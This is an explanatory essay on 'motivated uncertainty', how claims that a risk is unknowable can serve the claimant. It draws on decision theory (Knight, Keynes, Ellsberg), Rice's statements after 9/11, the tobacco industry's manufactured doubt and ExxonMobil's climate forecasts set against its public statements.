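# Motivated uncertainty: when claims that risks are unknowable serve the claimant's interests

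## What it means to call a risk unknowable, and who can gain from it

People responsible for preventing a disaster often say afterward that nobody could have known it was coming. Those who would have to pay for a precaution often say that nobody can yet know whether the danger is real. Such statements are sometimes true, but they can also spare the speaker blame, expense or regulation. The term "motivated uncertainty" covers the cases in which the speaker's gain explains the claim's strength, scope or timing.

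On 16 May 2002, a reporter asked Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, why the attacks of 11 September 2001 should not count as an intelligence failure. Rice replied, "I don't think anybody could have predicted" that the attackers would use a hijacked airliner as a missile (The White House, *National Security Advisor Holds Press Briefing*, 2002). Four months later, another reporter brought up intelligence that recent hearings had uncovered. "Somebody did imagine it," Rice answered, adding that the report dated from 1998, that the administration took office in 2001, and that "we did not know about the report" (The White House, *Remarks by the National Security Advisor Dr. Condoleezza Rice*, 2002).

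Between May and September, a claim about what anybody could have predicted became a claim about what a few officials had read. The two claims need different evidence, because an attack that surprised the people whose job was to expect it may still have been foreseeable.

### Risk, uncertainty and Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with a fair die, or by counting past outcomes. A champagne maker loses nearly the same share of bottles to bursting every year, so the loss is a cost like labour or materials. An insurer can't predict whether a particular building will burn, but can charge a steady premium for the risk of fire by covering enough buildings. Knight called the remaining cases "uncertainty". A manufacturer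 deciding whether to enlarge the works can estimate the outcome, and even how reliable that estimate is, but has no group of sufficiently similar decisions from which to count outcomes.

Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. In an earlier chapter of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, he allows for "all gradations" between the two and concedes that anyone can form a class of cases by loosening the standard of similarity. One could, for example, tally how many factory extensions succeed. People can therefore make a danger look as unique or as routine as they want by choosing how narrowly to describe it. The September 11 attacks were unprecedented if described as flying hijacked airliners into the World Trade Center, but hijackings and suicide bombings had both happened many times before 2001.

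John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, arranged his examples on a similar scale. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. At the far end he put the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, for which he saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability: "We simply do not know." Keynes added that people have to act anyway, and behave as if they had done a proper calculation. In February 1937 he could not put a number on the chance of a European war, but he could name the danger, and governments were already rearming against it. A speaker who shows that a risk has no calculable probability has therefore not shown that there was no warning of it.

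Some theorists treat all uncertainty as risk. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed the view that a rational person's bets reveal a probability for any event, however unusual, so long as the bets obey certain rules of consistency. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg tested that view with two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Urn II holds 50 of each. You pick a colour and win $100 if the ball drawn matches it.

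Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not mind which colour they bet on, but they preferred Urn II to Urn I for either colour. If p is the probability of drawing red from Urn I, preferring Urn II for a bet on red implies that p is below 1/2. Preferring Urn II for a bet on black implies that 1 − p is below 1/2, so p must be above 1/2. No number satisfies both conditions, so these people were not acting on any probability for Urn I.

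Ellsberg collected the answers informally, without a controlled experiment. A few economists told him they would stick to the rules of consistency, but many who saw that their choices broke those rules kept their choices on reflection, including Savage, whose rules they were. Ellsberg thought the urns differed in the quality of the information about them, which he called its ambiguity. Scanty evidence and conflicting sources both raise ambiguity, so a party can make a danger feel more ambiguous just by adding to the disagreement about it.

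Ellsberg's result seems to conflict with the usual argument for delay. His respondents avoided the urn with unknown odds, and he concluded that many people act as if the worst outcomes were "somewhat more likely" than they really estimate. This suggests that people would avoid a hazard with unknown odds. "We cannot know the risk, so let us carry on" persuades only an audience that sees carrying on as the familiar option and the precaution as the unknown one. People can also choose without knowing the probabilities, using rules that decision theorists have proposed, such as taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

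### A black swan for whom?

People now often say "black swan" where they used to say "nobody could have known." Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former trader, defines the term in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan*. A black swan is an event outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact, and people can concoct an explanation afterwards that makes it look predictable.

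In a footnote, Taleb calls it a severe mistake to look for an "objective Black Swan" that would be one for every observer, a restriction that people who borrow the phrase tend to leave out. The attacks of September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but certainly not for the perpetrators. The term therefore describes an event relative to what somebody expected. An executive who calls a loss a black swan is saying that the firm did not expect it, but leaves open whether its own engineers, its competitors or its regulator did. Taleb also argues that because some shocks will escape prediction, people should make themselves robust to being wrong, which weakens unpredictability as an excuse.

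The condition about explanations after the fact means that accusers who say "they should have known" also have something to prove. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once it has happened, makes warnings seem clearer than they were. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, opens by quoting the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but obscure and full of conflicting meanings before it.

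### Three claims that sound alike

"We did not know" is a claim about the speaker, and a memo, meeting minutes or a witness can refute it by showing that the speaker had the information. But "we" is ambiguous in a large organisation, where one office can hold a report that the decision-makers never see. "The government knew" and "the White House did not know" can then both be true.

"Nobody knew" is a claim about everyone, so one informed person anywhere refutes it. In the case of the September 2001 attacks, whether anyone knew depends on what counts as "informed". According to passages of the Commission's report reproduced in *Foresight — and Hindsight*, US intelligence heard in August 1998 that some Libyans wanted to fly a plane into the World Trade Center. The next month it circulated a report about an aircraft attack on an American city, from a source who had walked into a US consulate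 in East Asia. In August 1999 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, listed a suicide operation among the main ways Osama bin Laden's followers might hijack a plane. The Commission concluded that the possibility was "imaginable, and imagined." The Los Angeles Times' *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored* adds that the aviation authorities had considered the threat as early as 1998, discounted it and concentrated on explosives.

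These documents refute the claim that nobody thought of it, but they do not show that anyone outside the plot knew. Nobody had corroborated either of the 1998 reports, and an intelligence service that files thousands of rumours will have one on file that resembles almost any later event. To refute the claim that nobody knew, a critic has to find someone who had good grounds for believing the attack would happen, rather than someone who guessed correctly. Rice's wording in May was also more careful than the reporter's later paraphrase, which replaced "predicted" with "imagined".

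"Nobody could have known" is a claim about what an inquiry would have found. It can be false even when nobody knew, for instance if a cheap test would have exposed the danger and nobody ran it. Refuting it means showing that the data and the method existed at the time, and that a party in the claimant's position could reasonably have used them. Courts ask a related question, called foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable party in that position should have expected this kind of harm. The question concerns the kind of harm rather than its details. Before the September 11 attacks, the FAA had described that kind of attack in writing, although nobody may have been able to predict the attackers, the buildings or the date, and locking cockpit doors did not require knowing those details.

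If nobody could have known about a risk, then nobody knew, and so the speaker did not know. The reverse does not follow, because speakers who prove their own ignorance have not shown what others knew or what a search would have found. Speakers can fairly correct themselves by replacing the broad claim with the narrow one, but they mislead people if they have evidence only for "we did not know" and still accept the sympathy due to "nobody could have known".

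All of this also applies to future dangers. The claim then is that "nobody can know yet", and a critic can refute it by pointing to a study that someone could do now and that would reduce the uncertainty.

### What the claimant knows, and what the claim buys

A manufacturer may say that nobody knows whether its solvent harms workers. If it has test results showing harm, this is concealed knowledge. If it cancelled the test because it feared the result, this is wilful ignorance. If it ran the test and the result was unclear, or if no such test exists, this is sincere uncertainty.

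A manufacturer that says "We did not know" is lying if it has the test results in its files. If it cancelled the test, the statement is true but misleading, because listeners will assume it made an ordinary effort to find out. Wilful ignorance is harder for an outsider to detect than concealed knowledge, which leaves documents. Its traces are mostly gaps, such as a study that lost its funding or a question that no one put in writing, and these are easily mistaken for thrift or muddle. A manufacturer that never thought to ask does not fit well under concealed knowledge, wilful ignorance or sincere uncertainty, but a court applying foreseeability can still hold it responsible. Rice's account, taken as she gave it, is one of sincere uncertainty. The report predated the administration, and she described such warnings as "shards of intelligence" competing with hundreds of reports about car bombs.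 Her account does not settle whether someone in her office should have looked for them.

The plainest gain from claiming that a risk is unknowable is delay. Where an authority must demonstrate harm before it can act, a product stays on sale for as long as the harm counts as unproven. The claim can also help the claimant escape blame, because few people blame someone for failing to prevent the unforeseeable. Rice's answer in May was a response to a question about failure, and in 2007 a bank's finance chief used statistics in a similar way when he described market moves as 25-standard-deviation events. In court, the claim can lower damages. A defendant in a negligence case may owe nothing for harm that it had no reason to expect, but the claim helps much less under strict liability, which makes a party pay whether or not it was careless. The claim can also leave whoever runs an activity freer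 to act as they choose, because limits usually depend on some estimate of the danger, and without one the decision tends to fall back on their judgement.

In a thought experiment in Taleb's prologue, a legislator forces airlines to fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors, and the law takes effect on 10 September 2001. The law prevents the next day's attacks, so nobody ever learns that they would have happened. The airlines resent the cost, and voters may well vote the legislator out. If public life works roughly this way, officials who wait and afterwards say that nobody could have known will often do better than officials who act, even if they have no bad intentions.

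### Why a motive does not settle the matter

A company that profits from doubt may still be right that the matter is in doubt. Treating every convenient claim of ignorance as false would be the genetic fallacy, the error of judging a claim by its source instead of by the evidence for it.

If a claimant would call a danger unknowable whether or not it was, the claim is not evidence either way. By Bayes' rule, hearing the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by a ratio, which is the chance that the claimant would make it if it were true divided by the chance that they would make it if it were false. Suppose the odds start even, and an expert with nothing at stake would make the claim nine times in ten if it were true and one time in ten if it were false. The ratio is 9, and the odds rise to 9 to 1. Now suppose a defendant facing a lawsuit would make the claim in either case. The ratio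 is 1, and the odds stay even.

A defendant's motive for calling a risk unknowable can make the claim worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the claim less likely to be true than it was before the defendant spoke. The listener has to look at other evidence, such as the files, the published research and what others in the same position did. By the same reasoning, an admission that hurts the speaker is strong evidence, because few people would make it if it were untrue.

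People who warn of danger also have interests, such as budgets, audiences and votes, so the same reasoning applies to them. Even bystanders usually have some stake. *Learning to Expect the Unexpected* (Taleb, 2004) appeared in The New York Times on 8 April 2004, the day Rice testified before the 9/11 Commission. It calls the attack a black swan and criticizes the Commission's mandate for focusing on one disaster when nobody knows where the next will come from. Taleb held no office and had no record to defend, so his view that the attack was a black swan is stronger evidence than Rice's answer. But he also had a new edition of a book about randomness out that month, and a theory that the events that matter most are the ones nobody predicts.

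## Tobacco companies and the claim that nothing was proven

From 1954 until the late 1990s, American cigarette makers told the public that nobody had proved that smoking caused disease. For most of that time, outsiders could only guess whether the companies believed this. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release about 40 million pages of internal papers, so anyone can now compare what they told customers with what their chemists, lobbyists and lawyers wrote at the time.

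### The Frank Statement of 1954

*Tobacco and the invention of quitting* recounts that in 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported in an American medical journal that "excessive and prolonged use of tobacco" seemed to be an important factor in lung cancer. The historian Robert Proctor's *Should Historians Be Working for the Tobacco Industry?* points to earlier epidemiological studies in Germany and to a researcher, Roffo, who identified the cancer-causing chemical benzpyrene in tobacco smoke in the 1930s. Most Americans heard about the evidence later. In December 1952 Reader's Digest, then the world's most widely circulated publication, published "Cancer by the Carton". In 1953 a team at Sloan-Kettering Memorial Hospital in New York found that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours.

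In December 1953 the heads of the largest tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway say this meeting began a plan to delay public health measures by creating a false sense of controversy. A paper from that year in Hill & Knowlton's files describes "only one problem—confidence, and how to establish it". The companies gave a different account when the US government sued them. Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) pointed out that the government's own historian, Allan Brandt, had agreed under cross-examination that the key agreement of December 1953 was "to do good science, independent science." Both accounts could be right, since a company can pay for good science to reassure its customers.

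On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people. They wrote that authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer and that "there is no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and they promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They also wrote, in a passage reproduced by PBS, that nobody should lightly dismiss serious medical research, even if its results were inconclusive.

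The sentence about proof was defensible in January 1954, because respected doctors did say that the evidence fell short. But Claude Teague, a young chemist at RJ Reynolds, had surveyed 78 scientific papers for the company in 1953. He concluded that clinical studies "tend to confirm the relationship" between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer, and that animal tests, though inconclusive, indicated that tobacco probably contained carcinogens. He did not call this proof. In the advertisement, the companies told smokers that the evidence fell short of proof but left out what it suggested, which mattered more to a smoker deciding whether to quit.

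Teague's survey does not show what the company presidents believed. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the industry, later recalled that many industry officials in 1953 expected the charges to prove false. Jacobs had an obvious interest in saying so, but his account is plausible. It is much harder to believe that officials still expected this in the years that followed.

### What the companies wrote in private

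In 1956 Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, reported that cigarette smoke contained several compounds from a family that includes known carcinogens, and wrote that the company needed a way to remove them. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist met leading researchers in the United States and Canada, both inside and outside the industry, and reported that all but one believed smoking caused lung cancer, but the companies did not change their public statements.

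| Years | In company files | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–54 | Teague (RJ Reynolds): clinical studies tend to confirm a link with lung cancer | Reynolds and other companies: there is no proof |
| 1962–63 | Rodgman (RJ Reynolds): the evidence against smoking is "overwhelming", the evidence on the other side "scant" | RJ Reynolds, to a schoolteacher: medical science has been unable to establish a direct causal link with any human disease |
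| 1970–71 | Philip Morris's research director: the industry is interested in evidence that it believes denies the charge | Philip Morris's chairman, on television: "we do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous" |
| 1978 | A Lorillard scientist: the habit "can never be safe" | Philip Morris booklet: cigarettes "have never been proven unsafe" |

These pairs vary in strength. The 1978 statements came from different companies, and the research director's 1970 note concerns what evidence the industry wanted, which is not quite the same as what it believed. The pair from 1962 and 1963 is the most damaging because both halves came from RJ Reynolds. Rodgman also explained in 1962 that much of the research department's data was unpublished because it concerned carcinogenic compounds or material that the company might patent. Reynolds was therefore concealing relevant results from medical science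 while telling a teacher what medical science had failed to establish.

The people who ran the industry's public campaign could not claim ignorance, even if whoever wrote to the teacher had never seen Rodgman's report. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the companies' lobbying body, sent its president a memo that described the strategy of the previous two decades as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Panzer was complaining that the strategy no longer worked well enough with the public, and he had no reason to invent it for a reader who already knew it.

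### How to make doubt without faking data

An executive at Brown & Williamson put the same idea more bluntly in a 1969 memo, writing that "Doubt is our product" and that it was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The epidemiologist David Michaels adapted the line for the title of his 2008 book, *Doubt Is Their Product*. Scholars call an organised effort to make a finding look less settled than the evidence shows "manufactured doubt". Very little of it requires falsifying results.

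A funder can help keep a question open by choosing what gets studied. The companies kept their promise to fund research by setting up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, under a prominent geneticist, Clarence Cook Little. In 1957 Little wrote that the industry would support research until "direct experimental evidence" proved or disproved the charges. In a 1960 court case he testified that the committee had done no studies of tobacco smoke, because nobody had ever proved smoke to be carcinogenic and such a study would waste time. This policy meant that the committee would not find that proof itself. Little also refused to fund animal experiments, saying they were relevant only to animals, and the committee sponsored no epidemiology.

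In defence of the council, Philip Morris USA and its co-defendants said it had spent more than $300 million funding nearly 1,200 scientists, whose work produced at least 6,400 publications. They argued that independent scientists chose the projects, that grantees could publish whatever they found, and that some had published evidence linking smoking to disease. Brandt conceded at trial that the research eventually covered all the relevant areas, with differing emphases. But freedom to publish matters less if the funded research is about other questions, and when researchers surveyed the council's grantees in 1989, only one in six said that their work had anything to do with understanding smoking and health. Most of the grantees believed that smoking caused serious and often fatal diseases, yet in four decades the council never acknowledged that anyone had proved it.

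It is harder to show that the companies stopped a study because they feared the result. The council paid a laboratory, Microbiological Associates, for two large, long-term studies of mice that inhaled smoke. In January 1979 Thomas Osdene, a Philip Morris scientist, complained in a memo that the programme's main mission seemed to be proving that smoking causes cancer. The council's board turned down a third long-term study in 1980. In court the government presented this as suppression. The companies replied that the first study had failed to produce lung cancer in the animals, that nobody had shown that the board ever saw Osdene's memo, and that the project's own director agreed the decision was not unreasonable. Although the memo is good evidence of what Osdene thought the research was for, it is weak evidence that the board stopped it out of fear of the result.

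A second technique was to fault each kind of evidence for lacking something that only another kind could supply. According to Proctor's History News Network article, the industry dismissed epidemiology as mere statistics, animal experiments as irrelevant to humans, and findings from pathology as anecdotes. Each complaint has some truth in it. Epidemiologists observe people without controlling how they live, and results in mice may not hold for humans. Scientists deal with this by checking whether methods with different weaknesses support the same conclusion. Someone who discards each method for its own weakness never makes that comparison.

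Tobacco companies could also keep raising the standard of proof without saying what evidence would meet it. In June 1955, according to the newspaper report *Cause of Lung Cancer*, researchers following 188,000 men found that proven lung cancer was 90 times as common among men who smoked 40 cigarettes a day as among non-smokers. Timothy Hartnett, the research committee's chairman, replied that the study did not establish cause and effect, but he did not name a study that would.

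The tobacco companies' calls for more research were effective because they sounded responsible, and they also gave smokers a reason to wait. RJ Reynolds was still advertising in 1985 that the controversy over smoking and health "remains an open one". Some of the research the companies supported was excellent. They backed Wilhelm Hueper, whose studies convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer, because every additional cause of lung cancer made it easier to argue that cigarettes were not to blame.

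### Misleading people with true results

In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) used a computer model to study how much a propagandist can influence beliefs by passing on genuine findings. Simulated scientists choose between treatment A, which they know works half the time, and treatment B, which works slightly more often. They don't know whether B is slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round, those who think B is probably better try it a fixed number of times, share the results with their neighbours in the network, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

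Policy makers in the model run no trials. They start out sceptical of B, giving it on average a 25% chance of being the better treatment, and they update on the results of the scientists they listen to. Nobody fakes, hides or distorts a study, but the propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends the policy makers only those in which B happened to succeed less than half the time. Under many settings, the scientists all become more than 99% confident that B is better, while the policy makers become nearly certain that it is worse.

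The propagandist's raw material is bad luck, and small studies have more of it. Suppose B truly succeeds 55% of the time and a scientist tries it on ten patients. To find how often the study will make B look worse than A, add up the chances of zero, one, two, three and four successes:

0.0003 + 0.0042 + 0.0229 + 0.0746 + 0.1596 ≈ 0.26

About 26% of ten-patient studies will therefore point the wrong way. With a hundred patients, the chance of fewer than fifty successes is only about 13%. The difference grows if the total number of patients is fixed. Splitting a thousand patients into a hundred studies of ten produces about 26 misleading results, while splitting them into ten studies of a hundred produces one or two. A single study of all thousand would have less than a one in a thousand chance of pointing the wrong way.

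Each misleading result moves even a person who reasons correctly a little further from the truth. If B's success rate must be either 55% or 45%, a study with four successes and six failures is (0.45/0.55)² ≈ 0.67 times as likely under the first rate as under the second, so by Bayes' rule the reader should cut the odds that the rate is 55% by about a third. A policy maker who starts out 25% confident in the higher rate and sees ten such studies, with no evidence on the other side, ends up less than 1% confident.

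In the model, policy makers also hear from scientists directly, which helps balance what the propagandist tells them. The more scientists they consult, the harder they are to deceive. Weatherall and colleagues describe the outcome as a tug of war. When the propagandist is winning, a long scientific debate makes matters worse, because each round gives the propagandist more chance results to pass on. Paying for new studies and publishing only the favourable ones also works, but it is often less effective than collecting favourable studies by other people, and it is more expensive and easier to discredit.

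Journalists can produce a milder version of the effect by accident. When the modellers replaced the propagandist with a reporter who shared one result supporting each side in every round, policy makers still reached the truth, but much more slowly. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required US broadcasters to cover controversial subjects with balance, and Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used it to demand airtime.

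The model shows that such a strategy can work, and the modellers rely on the historical documents for evidence that it did. The model also assumes that policy makers never suspect anyone of filtering the evidence they see. It fits smoking poorly in one respect, because its propagandist does best when the true effect is small. A study of 249,000 holders of US government life insurance found lung cancer deaths about ten times as common among regular cigarette smokers as among non-smokers, and few large studies would miss an effect of that size by chance. For lung cancer, the companies probably gained more from sound research on other causes, such as Hueper's, and from disputing what counted as proof, than from studies that favoured them by chance.

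### An agreement never to concede

By the mid-1970s the companies feared that one of them would make concessions. In 1976 Tony Garrett, the chairman of Britain's Imperial Tobacco, proposed a common defence, code-named Operation Berkshire. In June 1977 the heads of seven of the largest tobacco companies met secretly at Shockerwick House, an English country house, to avoid "being picked off one by one". They agreed not to concede that smoking harms health, to promote controversy about whether it does, and to coordinate national trade associations through a new international committee.

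Because the companies had agreed with each other to keep calling the question open, they would do so whatever the evidence showed. The public could therefore learn nothing about smoking from their claims after 1977 that it was open.

*Social Studies of Science and denialism*, a review of the field, describes the tobacco campaign as a playbook that oil companies and other industries later adopted. Critics now compare AI firms to the tobacco companies as well.

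### "Everyone knew but no one had proof"

In the 1980s smokers and their families brought a new wave of lawsuits, many claiming that the companies had failed to warn them. The companies' lawyers continued to argue that the harm was unproven. They also argued that the public had always known about it, which would mean that smokers had chosen to take the risk. In one case the defence asked the judge to tell the jury that manufacturers have no legal duty to warn people about dangers they already know about.

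To support this, the companies hired historians. By Proctor's count, about thirty historians had testified for the defence by early 2004, and two for plaintiffs. *Everyone knew but no one had proof* (Proctor 2006) calls the two lines of argument "common knowledge" and "open controversy". Proctor has testified for plaintiffs, but the tension he describes is clear from the arguments themselves. If everyone knew that smoking was deadly, the cigarette makers knew too, so it cannot also be true that nobody was in a position to know.

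Historians testifying for the defence answered that popular and scientific knowledge are different, and that one can run ahead of the other. One of them, Joan Hoff, gave the example of chicken soup, which people trusted as a cold remedy long before any study supported it. This distinction removes the strict contradiction, and American courts allow defendants to argue inconsistent defences anyway. But it also weakens "everyone knew" to something like "everyone had heard". In a 1954 Gallup poll, about 90% of Americans had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer. When Gallup asked that year whether they thought it was a cause, 41% said yes. People who have heard that smoking might cause cancer, and then read in their newspaper that there is no proof, have not knowingly accepted a risk.

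The two defences also undermine each other in practice, because the more the companies succeeded in keeping the question open, the fewer smokers could have known the answer. In 1966, two years after the US Surgeon General's report identified smoking as a cause of lung cancer, 45% of smokers in a national survey still said that it definitely or probably was not a cause, or that they did not know.

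Defence historians mostly avoided this difficulty by leaving the companies out of their accounts. Several testified that they had not consulted the industry's internal files because they were studying only what the public could see. *Appendix for Fumo*, written by a historian who had worked for the industry's law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, recounts an instruction to restrict the research to "common knowledge" of the health risks and the difficulty of quitting.

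### R. A. Fisher and the test of dates

The companies also argued that their doubts were respectable because eminent scientists shared them. Their favourite examples were Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, and R. A. Fisher, who had laid much of the foundation of modern statistics. In 1957 and 1958 Fisher argued in print that some people's genes might make them more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Smokers would then have more lung cancer even if smoking did not cause it. This was a serious objection because researchers could not settle the matter by randomly assigning people to smoke for thirty years. British tobacco manufacturers paid Fisher as a consultant, so he was not entirely independent, but that had no bearing on whether his argument was sound.

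In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and several colleagues challenged the idea that a hidden gene explained smokers' higher rate of lung cancer by pointing out how much more common the gene would have to be among smokers. Suppose smokers get lung cancer ten times as often as non-smokers, but smoking has no effect. If only people with the gene got the disease, the gene would have to be ten times as common among smokers. If some people without it also got the disease, it would have to be more than ten times as common. No one had found a gene that differed this much between smokers and non-smokers. Researchers had also found that the death rate among people who quit fell further the longer they had stopped, although quitting does not change anyone's genes.

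The timing limits how far Fisher's doubts can excuse the companies. He published his objections three years after the 1954 Frank Statement, so the companies could not have been relying on them then. A study group formed with the US Public Health Service concluded in 1956 that excessive smoking caused lung cancer, and the Surgeon General told Congress much the same in 1957. Some honest doubters remained, however. Brandt acknowledged under questioning that "a group of skeptics" persisted after the Surgeon General implicated smoking in 1959, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link*. A company that called the question open in 1955 or even 1960 could name serious scientists who agreed, whatever its own chemists were telling it.

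In 1978, sixteen years after Fisher's death, Philip Morris was still writing that nobody had proved cigarettes unsafe. In 1990, RJ Reynolds wrote to an elementary school principal that scientists did not know what caused the diseases reported to be associated with smoking, and encouraged the principal to share this with the pupils. When asked in 1998 whether anyone had died from smoking, Philip Morris's chairman answered, "I just don't know." People who are sincerely unsure become less so as evidence accumulates, but the companies professed nearly the same uncertainty for more than four decades, while the evidence grew from a handful of studies to thousands.

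### The ruling of 2006

The US government sued the companies in 1999 under a civil racketeering law, alleging a conspiracy to defraud the public that began with the meeting at the Plaza Hotel. On 17 August 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, ruled against them in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006). She found that they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived" the public for more than fifty years.

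According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, Kessler found no proof that the companies had deliberately chosen not to market less hazardous cigarettes, but she saw "overwhelming evidence" for most of the government's other charges. She also could not make the companies pay for programmes to help smokers quit, because an appeals court had ruled out such remedies during the trial.

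She did order them to publish corrective statements in newspapers and on television. The companies appealed for years, and the statements finally ran in 2017 and 2018 (American Lung Association, *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*), starting 63 years after the Frank Statement.

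## Oil companies and the uncertainty of climate science

Oil companies had a better case than cigarette makers for claiming that the risks were uncertain. When an Exxon scientist briefed the company's top managers on global warming in 1977, the danger was decades away, and nobody could yet detect a human influence in the temperature records. The amount of warming depended on physics that scientists were still learning to model and on how much fuel people would burn. Critics say the companies nonetheless borrowed the tobacco industry's methods. Exxon's scientists recorded numerical forecasts, so outsiders can now check how much they knew.

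### Exxon's forecasts against the thermometer

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists for forecasts of global temperature. They found 16 forecasts in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five scientific publications from 1985 to 2003. Twelve of the forecasts came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academics. The other four came from outside research that company scientists had relayed.

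The researchers traced each graph to recover its numbers. They fitted a straight line to the forecast, from its publication to 2019 or to its last year if that came sooner, and compared the slope with that of the measured temperatures. A forecast counted as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the slopes included zero. They then repeated the comparison with temperature plotted against radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, instead of time. This second comparison allows for the fact that a model with the right physics can still forecast the wrong temperature if people burn more or less fuel than its makers assumed.

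| What counts as one forecast | Accurate against time | Accurate against forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 16 projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| Each of the 12 separate graphs or tables | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

The published figure of 63 to 83% accurate forecasts is the range across all four ways of counting. The forecast warming averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, compared with 0.19 ± 0.03°C in 18 academic and government models published between 1970 and 2007.

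A forecast with a wide error range passes this kind of test easily, and several of the 16 were high and low versions of the same calculation, so Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score, where 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than predicting no warming. The company's forecasts averaged 67%, compared with 69% for the independent models. The company's earliest forecast, from 1977, predicted too much warming and scored below zero when measured against forcing.

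The confidence of Exxon's scientists at the time is better evidence of what its managers knew in 1982 than the forecast's good score in 2019, because in 1982 the forecast could still have turned out wrong. The error range on the company's forecasts was about ±21%, compared with ±16% for independent academics, and it excluded zero human-caused warming. In 11 documents from 1979 to 1985, company scientists also estimated when the warming would stand out from natural fluctuations. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, announced in 1995 that scientists had detected a human influence on the climate.

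Exxon's scientists were confident that the world would warm but unsure by how much. Their uncertainty was close to what Knight called risk, since they could give a range for the warming and reasons for that range that other scientists shared.

### What the company said in public

In a 1988 memo, an Exxon public affairs manager proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Supran testified to the Senate Budget Committee that an internal strategy memo the following year also recommended putting more emphasis on costs and "political realities."

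In 2000, a year after Exxon merged with Mobil, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused "any significant global warming". In 2004 the company still said that scientific uncertainties limited anyone's ability to determine the human role in recent climate change. The median date its own scientists had predicted for detecting that role was 2000, and the IPCC had announced the detection in 1995.

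In 2015 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climatic effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good". An Exxon model from 1982 had predicted 1.3°C more warming at 600 than at 450. Tillerson may have meant effects such as droughts and storms, which a simple model of average temperature can't predict. Raymond's statement is harder to defend, because it concerned whether fossil fuels were warming the planet at all, and the company's scientists had left no room for doubt about that.

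Exxon's climate scientists published in journals and worked with academics, so other scientists could read their results, whereas RJ Reynolds's chemists kept much of their work on carcinogens unpublished. If Exxon concealed this knowledge, it did so only from people who read newspapers and not journals, a large group that includes most voters and shareholders.

### Counting the doubt, and ExxonMobil's replies

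When journalists first made comparisons like these in 2015, ExxonMobil called the allegations false and the quotations "deliberately cherry-picked", and told the public to "read the documents", according to Harvard University's *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*. The complaint about cherry-picking was reasonable, because anyone searching thousands of pages can find an embarrassing pair of sentences.

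In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) classified 187 documents by their position on climate change. The collection included internal papers, scientific articles and 36 "advertorials", which are paid advertisements written like editorials, from The New York Times. Among documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12% of the advertorials did so, while 81% expressed doubt. Twenty-four documents of various types mentioned the risk that climate policy would leave oil reserves worthless, but none of the advertorials did.

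ExxonMobil's main criticism of the method was that it treated two companies as one. Before the merger, Exxon produced the internal papers and Mobil the advertorials, so Mobil did not contradict itself by publicly doubting what Exxon's scientists privately accepted. This is a serious objection to the main comparison. In a 2020 reply and an addendum published the same month, Supran and Oreskes answered that Mobil had also done mainstream climate research before the merger, that Exxon had promoted doubt under its own name, and that the merged company had continued to do so. The objection does not apply to Raymond's and Tillerson's statements, because both men spoke for the company that had inherited Exxon's research.

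The classification also depends on judgement. The two researchers had to decide whether a sentence about the limits of models expressed ordinary scientific caution or cast doubt on the whole subject, and they already had a view of the company. They published 121 pages of supporting material so that others could check their decisions. Genre also explains part of the gap, because people write advertisements to persuade and journal articles to report. But an advertiser can leave out inconvenient findings without denying them, and most of these advertorials did more than leave them out.

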